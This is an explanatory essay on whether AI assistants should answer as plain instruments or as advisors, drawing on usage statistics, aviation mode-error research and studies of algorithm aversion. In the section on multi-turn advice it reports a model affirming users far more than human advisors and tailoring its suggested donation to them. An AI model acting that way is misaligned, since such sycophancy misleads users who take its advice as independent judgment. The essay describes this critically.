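# When an AI assistant should act as a neutral instrument rather than an advisor

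## What separates an instrument from an advisor

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to do sums and look up facts, and also tell them about difficult decisions and bad days. For some of these messages, the most useful reply is a result with nothing added, like one from a calculator or dictionary. For others, the person wants something closer to an advisor, who takes an interest in their circumstances and offers a view. The assistant can judge which they want only from the message and the conversation before it.

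The same figure, 15%, can appear in different kinds of messages to an AI assistant. One person types "What is 15% of 2,340?" Another types "Is 15% of my pay too much to save?" A third types "I just lost 15% of my savings and feel sick."

The first message is an instrumental request, which is a request for a calculation, lookup, conversion or similar result that depends only on the inputs, not on the user's feelings or values. The answer is 351 whether the user is a student doing homework or someone about to miss a loan payment, so the assistant does not need to know which.

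The question about pay, by contrast, is an advisory request. It asks for a view on what the user should do, and a good answer depends on the user's goals and situation. Somebody paying 25% interest on a credit card should probably clear the debt before saving much, while a 50-year-old with no pension may need to save more than 15%. The assistant has to ask about the user's goals and situation, guess at them, or explain how the answer would change with them.

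The third message contains no question. It is an expressive message, one that shares a feeling or an experience, sometimes without asking for information or action. An assistant could correctly reply that recovering from a 15% loss takes a gain of about 17.6%, but that would be nearly useless as a first reply to someone who feels sick.

A mixed request combines two or more of these. "I just lost 15% of my 2,340 in savings and feel sick. What's left?" calls for a calculation, whose answer is 1,989, and shows that the writer is in some distress. Evidence suggests that emotional messages usually take this form. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picked out the expressive conversations, and one of the two researchers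 read 100 of them from each country. Nearly all of those also included a request for information, advice or a task. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who then went silent, and wanted to know what to do.

These results call for caution because the classifier was poor at this category. Only 35% of the conversations it called expressive had been labelled that way by hand, so a sample of them would still include many requests. One person also did all the reading. Still, the examples are easy to recognise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that the disclosure cannot be separated from the request, since the request is about the disclosure. That seems right for the user with the silent seller, but less clearly so for the user with the prescription, because what a medicine does doesn't depend on the user's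 state of mind. The symptoms affect what else the assistant should mention.

### Content, additions and tone

An assistant can vary the content, additions and tone of a reply separately. The content is the result itself, such as the 351 or the 1,989. The additions are anything the assistant puts beside the result without the user having asked for it, such as a warning, a suggestion, a word of sympathy or a question in return. The tone is how the reply is worded, and it includes warmth, meaning a friendly and empathetic style. Additions and tone sometimes overlap ("I'm sorry, that's a hard thing to see" is a bit of both), but the content is clearly distinct from them, at least for instrumental requests.

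The sentiment of a message, meaning the mood it conveys, must never change the content of an instrument's answer. When a user asks for the product of two numbers, the answer depends only on those numbers. People who give a machine a calculation don't intend to do it themselves, so they are poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. An error that appeared only when the user sounded upset would be worse than a random one of the same size, because it would affect people who may be about to act on the number in a hurry. An instrument should therefore have tone invariance, meaning that a correct answer stays the same when only the emotional wording of the question changes. Experimenters can test for it by asking the same question in different moods.

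The word "only" matters in that definition because upset messages often contain facts too, and those facts can change the answer or call for an addition to it. If the user with 2,340 in savings writes in despair that the 15% loss has now happened twice, the answer changes to about 1,691 because of the second loss, not the despair. "I feel sick" describes a mood after a bad day on the stock market, but a symptom after a handful of tablets. If the person who took the tablets asks for the maximum daily dose, the assistant should still give the figure on the packet accurately, but it now has an overwhelming reason to add that the person should get medical help at once.

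Advice is harder to pin down because the user's feelings can be evidence. If someone lies awake worrying about an empty emergency fund, that tells a sensible advisor something about their goals and should affect how much the advisor recommends saving. The user's feelings shouldn't change the advisor's account of the facts, such as what 15% of their pay comes to, what the debt costs each month, and whether the plan will leave enough for rent. An advisor who calls a bad plan sound because the user seems fragile is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with or praising a user beyond what the facts support.

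Additions and tone don't need to be fixed the way the result is. A gentle sentence before "1,989" doesn't change the number, and a brisk reply suits a user who typed only the sum. How much to add can reasonably depend on the stakes, what the user said earlier, and whether the assistant sits inside a spreadsheet or a counselling service. But additions can spoil a result without changing it. "351, which is a lot to be spending" gives the right number but influences how the user reads it, and a correct balance is hard to find at the bottom of four paragraphs of comfort. Whatever the assistant adds, the user should be able to find the result at once and trust that anyone else would get the same one.

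### Intrusion and missed need

Intrusion is the error of adding advice, sympathy or warnings when the user wanted only the result. Somebody at a restaurant types "18% of 64" and gets 11.52, followed by a paragraph on tipping customs and a reminder to watch the cost of eating out. All of this may be true, but the user needed only the number so they could pay and leave.

Missed need is the opposite error, in which the assistant returns only the result when the user needed advice, a warning or support. For example, a user writes, "My rent goes up to 1,450 next month and I take home 2,100. I don't know how I'll manage. What does that leave?" The assistant replies, "650." The subtraction is right, but the reply ignores the user's worry about managing. The assistant could have added one line offering to go through the rest of the budget.

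Both replies have correct content, so a test that checks only correctness would pass both. The two errors also trade off. An assistant that never comments cannot intrude, but it will miss needs that it would usually catch by commenting on everything.

People who favour restraint think intrusion is the bigger problem. They argue that adults generally know what they are asking for, and that a program that keeps second-guessing them is tiresome and a little insulting. People who favour concern reply that someone in trouble often asks a small, answerable question first, and that answering only that question can end the conversation. Both sides can accept that both errors happen. They disagree partly about how much harm each error does and partly about the base rate, meaning how common each kind of request is among all requests.

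### How common each kind is

The most widely cited count comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which automatically classified a large sample of conversations. The split was about 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of Claude conversations, people seek a view on what to do in their own lives.

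"Asking" includes both instrumental and advisory use, so it can't be read as a measure of either. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three categories to 37,845 Australian conversations and includes the instructions given to its classifier. Their examples of asking include who was president after Lincoln, which is a lookup, and what to look for when choosing a health plan, which is a request for advice. "Doing" has a milder form of the same problem, since it includes both pulling names and dates out of a text and drawing up a project timeline with its risks.

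The label "asking" has become more misleading over time. In February, OpenAI (2026) defined asking, for its regular Signals data on ChatGPT use, as seeking "information or advice". By October, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) described it as seeking "information or clarification". Yet Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that the classifier still used the same instructions as in the 2025 study. Readers who see only the newer description could easily mistake the asking share for a count of lookups.

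"Expressing" has a different weakness. In the instructions that Ma and colleagues printed, it covers any message that neither asks for information nor requests a task, so a plain "thanks" gets the same label as a confession of despair. UNU notes that when the 2025 study sorted ChatGPT messages by topic, only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. The scheme also allows only one label per message, so the statistics don't show mixed requests like that of the person with 1,989 left, who feels sick and wants a subtraction.

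Counts by topic help a little. According to Rijo, programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests in September 2026, so requests that the classifier labels as calculation must be rarer than that. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, health and fitness, was the largest group at 28.1%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five now seeks information. That category can include requests for advice as well as lookups, because the same topic scheme puts questions about products to buy there, such as "which of these phones should I get?"

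The mix also shifts with the setting. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), while asking remains the largest category outside work. Most of the Australian conversations were classified as doing, and most of those conversations were work-related. A base rate from one product or group of users is therefore an unreliable guide to another. The figures support only the modest conclusion that lookups and requests for advice are both common, and that messages that only share a feeling are a small minority.

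That minority may be growing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each user's first three active months with the last three and found that the expressive share of conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points. Their classifier often labeled as expression what a human reader considered a request, so the measured share is an upper bound, but a rise within the same users is harder to dismiss. They offer two explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Users may have learned that giving more context gets better answers, or newer, more conversational models may lead them to share more.

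The second explanation depends on how the models talk, which developers shape through training. They first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then on grades that people or other models give its replies. After the first stage, the model can continue text in almost any voice, so the voice a user meets, chatty or clipped, comes largely from the examples developers chose and the replies graders preferred. Anthropic, for instance, writes that it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic. In one exercise, it had the model write two replies to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of the model graded them against the company's written principles.

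## What automation research shows about modes and user expectations

People come to an assistant with expectations, however its developer trained it to reply. Psychologists call a person's working idea of how a machine behaves a mental model. A mental model can be wrong about the engineering and still be useful if it predicts how the machine will respond when the person presses a button or types a line. Someone who thinks of a chat assistant as a calculator expects a number back, while someone who thinks of it as a confidant expects a different kind of reply.

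A machine's behavior is harder to predict when it has modes, meaning states in which the same input has different effects. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a remote control that works four devices. Someone presses the VCR button and starts a film. The phone rings and they press mute, but nothing happens, because mute is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. Acting as if a system were in one mode when it is in another is called a mode error.

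Users make mode errors when an action works one way in one mode and another way in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, quote the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who advised designers who want more mistakes to "change the rules" in this way. Early research on mode errors dealt mainly with simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user acted. Sarter and Woods wanted to know what happens with machines that also act by themselves.

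### What pilots got wrong

One study surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline about the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. The system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. About two thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with a complaint were probably more likely to reply, so these shares may be too high. The pilots' descriptions of what had happened are more useful. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without anyone commanding it to, for example by abandoning the chosen rate of climb because the airspeed had drifted too far.

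Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training on it. Few had trouble with routine tasks. But when asked just before takeoff how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake. They did not mention switching off the autothrottle, which would push the throttles forward again at that speed. One of the four who remembered this step thought it was standard procedure but did not know the reason for it.

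Sarter and Woods built the flight out of situations that had already caused trouble, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary flying. For the abandoned takeoff, they recorded what pilots said rather than what they did. Two pilots later argued that they could have held the throttles back by hand. The researchers doubted it, since a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to push forward is unlikely to be ready for it.

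The pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. They relied on a few familiar methods, so they seldom discovered on ordinary flights what they had misunderstood.

Experience may not close such gaps. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed questionnaires in which 178 airline pilots explained why a properly working system had done something unexpected. When an aircraft overshot a turn, which could also happen with a pilot flying by hand, 83% gave only sound explanations. When an aircraft missed an altitude restriction during a descent, which depends on calculations hidden from the crew, 21% gave only sound explanations. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted who would do well. A chat assistant resembles the second case because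 users never see how it has classified their message.

### When the machine changes mode by itself

The person with the remote control forgot a setting they had made. In an indirect mode change, the system changes the mode itself, based on its interpretation of the user's inputs, its internal logic and the conditions around it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call the usual result an automation surprise, in which the system does something its users did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

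One such change contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods reconstruct it as follows:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude the crew had entered earlier, and the system moved by itself into a mode for settling at that altitude.
2. A pilot, probably unaware of this, selected a lower altitude.
3. Because of the mode it was in, the system responded by starting an "open descent", with the engines at idle and no regard for altitude limits programmed earlier.
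4. The crew had no reason to expect a change of mode and apparently missed the display that announced it. They discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

The pilot made a normal input that meant something else at that moment. Mauro and colleagues included a similar event in their questionnaire, and only about half the pilots who received it gave consistently sound explanations.

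A chat assistant could go through the same steps, as in this invented exchange. A user doing their accounts has asked for six sums and received six bare numbers. Their seventh message is "Drowning in receipts here, what's 15% of 2,340?" The assistant takes "drowning" as a sign of distress and switches from calculating to counselling, so it replies with 351 and a few sentences about money worries. The user copies the number without reading the sentences, then types "And the rest?", wanting 1,989. Because the assistant bases each reply on the whole conversation, which now includes its own words of comfort, it takes the question to be about the user's worries and asks what else has been weighing on them.

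If a user asks a chat assistant for a sum and gets comfort instead, the mistake isn't fatal, and the user can type the sum again. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. The first condition mostly doesn't apply to a chat assistant that waits for each message, but the second surely does. The feedback in this example is fairly strong, because the user can see the unwanted paragraph of comfort.

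The opposite mistake, in which the user believes the assistant is watching for problems when it is only calculating, is harder to see because the only sign is a warning that never appears. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied were bad at noticing absences. When the experimenters cut the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the matching indicators vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, and some still took several minutes to realise. A user who has had warnings from an assistant before could easily take its silence as a sign that all is well. User complaints will therefore tend to reveal unwanted advice more often than advice that was needed but not given.

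### Stages of automation

In a widely used model from 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Each stage can be automated to a different degree.

People's requests to an assistant fit this scheme fairly well. Finding the interest rate on a savings account is acquiring information, and working out what 2,340 would earn there in a year is analysing it. Saying whether the user should move their savings only partly automates selecting a decision, because the user still makes the choice. An assistant that can use the bank's website might then move the money, which is acting.

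Intrusion often means going a stage further than the user asked. The diner who typed "18% of 64" wanted analysis but also got help with a decision about eating out. Missed need can mean stopping a stage too soon, as when the tenant got "650" and nothing about how to manage on it. The four-stage model doesn't cover sympathy. Someone who writes only that they feel sick about their savings isn't asking for any of the stages, so a designer who used this model alone would overlook messages that express feelings.

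### When people accept a machine's judgment

People may not want a machine's help with a decision, even when it is able to help. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) examined when people accept such help, using four laboratory studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. They expected people to trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which are open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition.

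*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Boston University's summary of the research, describes a field study that used four Facebook ads. Each ad offered either dating or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the researchers' own short account, reports click rates for dating advice of about 2.1% when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as equal.

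The study measured clicks on ads, which show interest rather than reliance. It suggests that people accept a machine's advice when they think numbers can settle the question. It doesn't show that they want machines only for instrumental requests, because financial advice is advice too. People's belief about whether numbers can settle a question is easy to shift. In another experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings drive them. Some in each group also read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions. On the researchers' measure, reliance was 0.22 among participants who read that feelings drive prices and read nothing about these abilities, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 in the other three groups.

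If that result is general, the reluctance should fade with chat assistants, which write poems and condolences on request. Studies that pool many experiments don't settle this, because they mix very different kinds of AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups relative to the spread of individual scores, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. They think the aversion depends strongly on context and is "often an artifact of how researchers study it".

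A second pooled analysis bears more directly on the distinction between instrument and advisor. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, Jackson Lu and colleagues examined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task needed no personal treatment. They were happy for it to forecast a product's sales but reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even though it does that at least as well as people. Diagnosis is about as objective as a task can be, so objectivity alone can't explain the preference. Since instrumental requests by definition need no personal treatment and advisory requests nearly always do, this evidence suggests that people are likely to welcome an assistant's calculations but resist its advice.

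Recent experiments with chatbots don't show that resistance. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants judge answers to objective and subjective economic questions, labelled as the work of human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the answers labelled as human. But judging an economist's answer is very different from asking what to do about a marriage, so this tests subjectivity more than personal advice.

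Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision with no correct answer. Their 572 participants included both decision-makers and advisors. Decision-makers chose how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, chatting with a human advisor or getting no advice. They rated the model as more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92) and its advice as better (d = 0.89). Yet average donations did not differ significantly between the three groups (£25.80 with the model, £28.30 with a human advisor and £30.40 with no advice).

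So participants liked the advice but did not detectably act on it. The human advisors were also a weak baseline, since they were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation against the model's 525, and more than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. The model also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, so some of its appeal may have been sycophancy. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but the donations it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the user's perspective. An advisor should do that to some extent, but a user who took the suggestion as an independent judgment would have the wrong mental model of its source.

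Another recent study, *Tailored to you* (2026), found that after a week of asking chatbots for advice, people felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend (d = 0.62) or an expert in the subject (d = 0.66). The week of practice probably contributed to this. Still, the newer results together make it hard to argue that an assistant should stick to calculation because people don't want advice from machines, since many evidently do. Neither the ratings nor the comfort scores measure whether the advice is good for them.

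Developers can't find out what users will accept by asking language models. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), researchers had eight language models rate their trust in humans and algorithms for various tasks. Five of the eight rated humans significantly higher on every task. Those ratings look more like the aversion to algorithms in older studies of people than like the newer results with chatbots.

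### Tool or partner

Users don't seem to have one settled mental model of a chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted people's conversations by whether they treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion. The assistant conversations were mostly about tasks, most often drafting emails (about 11%) and language work such as translation (11%). Of the companion conversations, 43% were roleplay and 24% concerned mental health. Companion conversations also grew longer over time.

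The roles of assistant and companion overlap in the same products. *Digital Companionship* (2025) recruited heavy users of ChatGPT, which is sold mainly as a productivity tool, and Replika, which is sold as a companion. The researchers concluded that companionship and assistance lie on a spectrum and that the usual division is misleading. Heavy users are the most likely to have found several uses for a product, so the overlap may be smaller among other users.

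What people want also depends on the role they have in mind. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) surveyed 148 undergraduates, who wanted different qualities from a structured coach than from a warm friend. Their preference between the two varied with their well-being and their trust in AI. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025) found that guide-like roles, such as a genie, best suited commands to voice assistants, while companion-like roles best suited social talk. It proposes replacing the single "assistant" role with one that changes with the conversation.

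That proposal would suit people's expectations, but it would also create more modes. If the assistant's role changes with the conversation, each change could be an indirect mode change. Also, someone's use of the assistant as a companion last night is little guide to what they want when they paste in a column of figures this morning.

### Showing the mode, setting it and having fewer

Pilots usually select the cockpit's mode and can see it displayed, whereas a chat assistant infers its mode from the user's words and normally doesn't display it. Most chat users also lack the training and checks that pilots get. These differences put chat users at a disadvantage, but they can read a reply before acting on it and are rarely as short of time as a pilot on final approach.

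Some of the pilots entered a new target into the flight management system, forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods compare this to the way people talk to a human colleague, who would understand without further instruction. A chat assistant can often avoid this problem by inferring what the user left unstated, which is much of its appeal, but it can also infer and act on something the user never intended.

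The first remedy the field proposes is to show users which mode the system is in. Andre and Degani illustrate the need for this with a car's cruise control. Degani had set it to 40 miles per hour on a rainy night, then used the accelerator to drive at 60 for about ten miles and forgot the cruise control was on. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal to slow down. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over, and the car surged into an intersection, which happened to be empty. Nothing in the car showed that the system was engaged, so even a driver who understood it perfectly could not have known its state by looking at the controls.

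For a chat assistant, the equivalent might be a small label such as "calculating" or "advising". This would be easy to add, but the aviation evidence suggests that it would not do much alone. The cockpit at Bangalore displayed its mode, and the crew apparently missed it. Someone scanning a reply for a number is no more likely to study a label. They are more likely to notice the layout, so putting the result on its own line, with any additions clearly below it, is probably more informative.

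The second remedy is to let the user set the mode, and pilots' choices in the simulator study offer some support for it. They could use a simple panel, whose modes generally respond only to direct commands, or program a longer sequence into the computer. For one task at low altitude, 93% of the experienced pilots used the panel. For an unplanned descent from cruising altitude, when they had more time, 79% programmed the computer. People who know a system well seem to want a plain instrument when they are busy, and a "just the answer" switch would give chat users that option.

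However, such a switch would bring back the oldest kind of mode error. A user could turn it on for a week of bookkeeping, forget about it as Degani forgot his cruise control, and later describe a serious problem to an assistant that is set not to comment. A setting that expired with the conversation would limit the damage. The personality settings in current products are a poor substitute for the switch if they change the assistant's tone but don't control what it adds to its answers.

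Sarter and Woods also warn that if a system checked with its user before acting but could not infer what the user intended, it would have to question almost everything and would interrupt at the wrong times. Clarifying questions from a chat assistant carry the same risk.

The last remedy, which Sarter and Woods list first, is to have fewer and simpler modes. Taken literally, this would mean an assistant that only calculates or one that always counsels, and neither would work because lookups and requests for advice are both too common. But Norman's recipe for errors also implies a remedy, since modes cause trouble when they change what an input does. An assistant that kept tone invariance in every mode and always gave the result first would return 1,989 to the user with the receipts whether or not it thought they were upset. If it guessed their mood wrong, they would lose only a few seconds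 to reading.

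## How a system can tell which kind of request it has received

An assistant that always puts the result first still has to work out whether the user wants a result. Search engine designers faced an earlier version of this problem. In 2002 the computer scientist Andrei Broder divided web searches into informational (to learn something), navigational (to reach a particular site) and transactional (to do something online, such as buy a ticket). He had no separate category for feelings or advice, so a search for "quit job or stay" would count as informational.

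### Schemes built for chat

In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) tried to classify everything people ask of a chatbot. They identified 57 types of request, grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes, from 1,193 conversations in WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of chats with AI systems.

Several of the types correspond to instrumental or advisory requests. "What is the square root of 144?" is a calculation and "What is the population of Tokyo?" is a direct fact question, and both are instrumental. Feasibility assessments, which concern whether a plan could work, and evaluative judgments, which concern how good something is, are advisory when the plan is the user's own. But the six modes don't separate instrumental requests from advisory ones. Calculation shares a mode with feasibility assessment, and the question about Tokyo's population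 shares one with restaurant recommendations. A system that sorted messages only by mode would therefore group lookups with advice, as the "asking" label does.

The taxonomy's treatment of feelings is less clear. It defines an emotional expression as a reaction to something the chatbot wrote, such as "Wow, that's beautiful!", and classifies "I'm feeling down today" as background information. But in one of the annotated conversations, a user's regret about their choice of degree is labeled "emotional expression".

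Three researchers in Shelby and colleagues' study settled the categories by discussion, and one of them then labelled 294 new conversations. All 1,247 user messages fitted somewhere, which shows that the scheme is broad enough, but the study did not measure how often two coders would pick the same label. The scheme allows several labels per message, so it can record mixed requests.

For *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) interviewed eight information clerks at Munich Airport, who had more than 120 years of experience between them, and sorted the 720 requests the clerks recalled into 20 main categories. The most useful distinction for a chat assistant is between rules and recommendations. A traveller who asks whether they have to go through passport control wants a rule, which is the same for anyone in their position, while one who asks where to eat wants someone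 to narrow down the choice. One clerk remarked that a hungry person doesn't want to see the menu of every restaurant in the area.

An outside assessor relabeled 147 of these requests, and the two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The agreement was high, but the assessor also knew the situation behind each request, which Kilian and Elsweiler considered essential for interpreting it and which a chat assistant often doesn't know.

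*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) treats prompts as speech acts, meaning things people do by saying something, such as ordering, asking or thanking. The study covers 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Its coding scheme separates prompts that only greet or thank (about 2%) from prompts that ask for something. For those that ask for something, it records whether the wording is direct and whether it includes a politeness marker. For tasks, it also records whether the wording names the action. The scheme doesn't separate lookups from advice, so "Should I quit?" would presumably count as an information-seeking question alongside "Who wrote this song?"

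Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the whole set, GPT-5.5 made a second pass, and the two linguists checked and corrected the labels. In a trial on 100 prompts, they found the models about as accurate as four human annotators, but did not calculate a formal measure of agreement.

### What the wording gives away

Grammatical form is the most obvious cue. A question mark suggests that the user wants information, a verb like "translate" suggests a task, and a plain statement suggests that the user is just telling the assistant something.

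A traveller who says "I missed my flight" at an airport desk is asking what to do next. Kilian and Elsweiler found that people often asked for instructions this way, with statements like "I need to get to this hotel". The clerks may have left out a question when they retold these exchanges, but the researchers think it more likely that travellers talked like this. Šekrst and Karlić found that statements such as "I need this song translated" made up about half of the indirect requests they found from ChatGPT users.

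A system can't reliably identify the kind of request from its wording alone, because people can phrase the same request in many ways and use the same phrasing for different requests. For example, "Can you translate this?" is phrased as a question about the assistant's abilities, but it is a request for a translation. Users also seem to be spelling out less. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of requests made indirectly rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. Among requests for tasks, the share that never named the action rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Follow-up messages account for some of that increase, but the share also rose in opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%.

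Šekrst and Karlić think users have come to trust the system to fill in the gaps. That is plausible, but ChatGPT also gained many new users in those two years, and people choose which conversations to share. Few users say what kind of answer they want. Only 18 of the 2,000 prompts paired a question with an instruction such as "Answer in one word."

Courtesy is also easy to mistake for emotion. A user who writes "Hi, so sorry to bother you again, could you please turn 40 miles into kilometres?" needs only the answer, 64.4. The apology is a polite preamble and is almost no evidence of how the user feels. Politeness markers appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025, so a system that treated them as emotional appeals would mostly be responding to routine politeness.

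A better cue than grammar is whether a stranger could check the answer without knowing anything about the user. Anyone can check a square root, for example. But a checkable answer isn't always what the user wants. In one of the conversations that Shelby and colleagues annotated, a user with a job asked whether it was possible to quit and retake the college entrance examination. The chatbot correctly replied that of course it was. The user then wrote that they regretted their degree, and after that they were still hesitating and would like some advice. They had probably wanted advice from the start. The cue can also mislead in the other direction. A limerick about a cat has no right answer to check it against, but a user who requests one isn't asking for guidance.

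A stated personal stake is stronger evidence of an advisory request, but it can also mislead. A traveller at Munich asked, "I have asthma. Am I allowed to bring my inhaler on the plane?" The question is personal and mentions an illness, but the answer is a rule. The request "best laptop under $800" contains no "I" or "my", yet a good answer depends almost entirely on who will use the laptop and for what.

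Disclosed feelings are probably the riskiest cue, because it is so noticeable when a system reacts to them wrongly. "Drowning in receipts" is a figure of speech. "Ugh, that's not what I meant at all" expresses real annoyance, but the user needs a better answer, not comfort. Automatic detection of feelings can also be poor, as it was in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study. A calm message doesn't prove that the writer is calm, since some people in serious trouble write in short, flat sentences.

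### What surrounds the words

Earlier messages often show what a user wants when the latest one is unclear. More than half of the prompts Šekrst and Karlić sampled were follow-ups, and a fragment like "to English" makes sense only in context. But users can change the subject without warning. If someone discusses a breakup for ten messages and then asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the question may be for homework and have nothing to do with the breakup.

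Some assistants carry over memories from earlier conversations, and these go out of date in the same way, but over months. If a user mentioned a divorce in spring and asks in autumn how to split a bill two ways, they are probably asking about lunch rather than the divorce.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, tried to train models to infer what users leave unsaid. Chat logs don't record what users believed or wanted, so the researchers simulated users with hidden mental states, partly steered by 14 modes derived from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. One model wrote replies with access to the hidden state, and other models learned to imitate those replies without it. Each state had a slow-changing part, such as values and constraints, and a short-lived part, such as mood. A memory feature could use the same separation to keep a user's nut allergy on record but not a passing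 bad mood.

The training raised scores on a test of following users' preferences by 27 to 41 percentage points, but the hidden states were invented. The tests covered preferences and reasoning about beliefs. They did not measure whether a model that had learned to look for unspoken needs would still do a plain calculation without looking for them.

The product in which the assistant runs is also a cue. The airport clerks used a similar cue when people asked where the post office was. Callers were usually planning a trip, so "Terminal 2, in the arrivals hall" was enough, but people at the counter were about to walk there and needed directions. The rule is sensible, though it would fail anyone who phoned from inside the terminal. An assistant in a company's payroll software could make the same kind of mistake. Most questions there are instrumental, but an employee who asks how much notice pay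 they would get if they resigned on Friday may be thinking about much more than the figure.

### A classifier for requests for advice

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, needed a large set of advice requests and built a program to find them. They define such a request as an opening message that asks the assistant to help the user decide something about their own situation. Starting with 1,768,604 English opening messages from three public collections, the program works as follows:

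1. It searches the start of each message for keywords and phrases about shopping, travel, careers, finance, media, food and lifestyle, or advice in general ("what should I do").
2. If a message has none of these, it compares the meaning with 23 sample requests, such as "Any pizza recommendations?" To do this, it turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists align. A score of 0.80 or more lets the message through. The margin is thin, because even a typical message scores about 0.77. After this step, 535,612 messages remain.
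3. It removes obvious tasks, such as instructions to rewrite a text or play a character.
4. It gives what is left to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, which answers YES or NO. This leaves 16,447 messages, or 0.93% of the original set.

The language model is instructed to judge meaning rather than phrasing. It should answer YES if the user wants help choosing between options, a recommendation, a plan, advice on a personal situation, or a check on a decision. It should answer NO for tasks such as writing code or translating, for questions about the assistant itself, and for factual or how-to questions "with no personal stake". Lookups are mainly distinguished from requests for advice by that last phrase, which relies on the cue that the example of the traveller with the inhaler shows to be unreliable.

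The 0.93% is far below Anthropic's figure of roughly 6% for personal guidance, partly because the program reads only opening messages and excludes medical questions.

The program probably misses many advice requests as well. Baek and colleagues report that the first two steps have a recall of 98.4% to 99.6%, where recall means the share of real advice requests that get through. But the figure appears to come from a sample of rejected messages, of which 0.4% to 1.6% were advice requests, and that rate is not the share of all advice requests that were missed. These steps rejected about 1.23 million messages, so those rates would mean roughly 5,000 to 20,000 missed requests, compared with 16,447 found. If so, the program missed between about a quarter and just over half of all advice requests.

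It is harder to tell how often a YES was right, because the study's two human annotators checked the features of replies and the topic labels but not the YES or NO decisions. Some of the published examples look doubtful. One user wrote only that they were 60 and had achieved nothing, which would ordinarily be read as an expressive message. A separate model later classified 859 of the 16,447 messages as information and news, a group meant for factual questions and explanations, so the set may also include some lookups.

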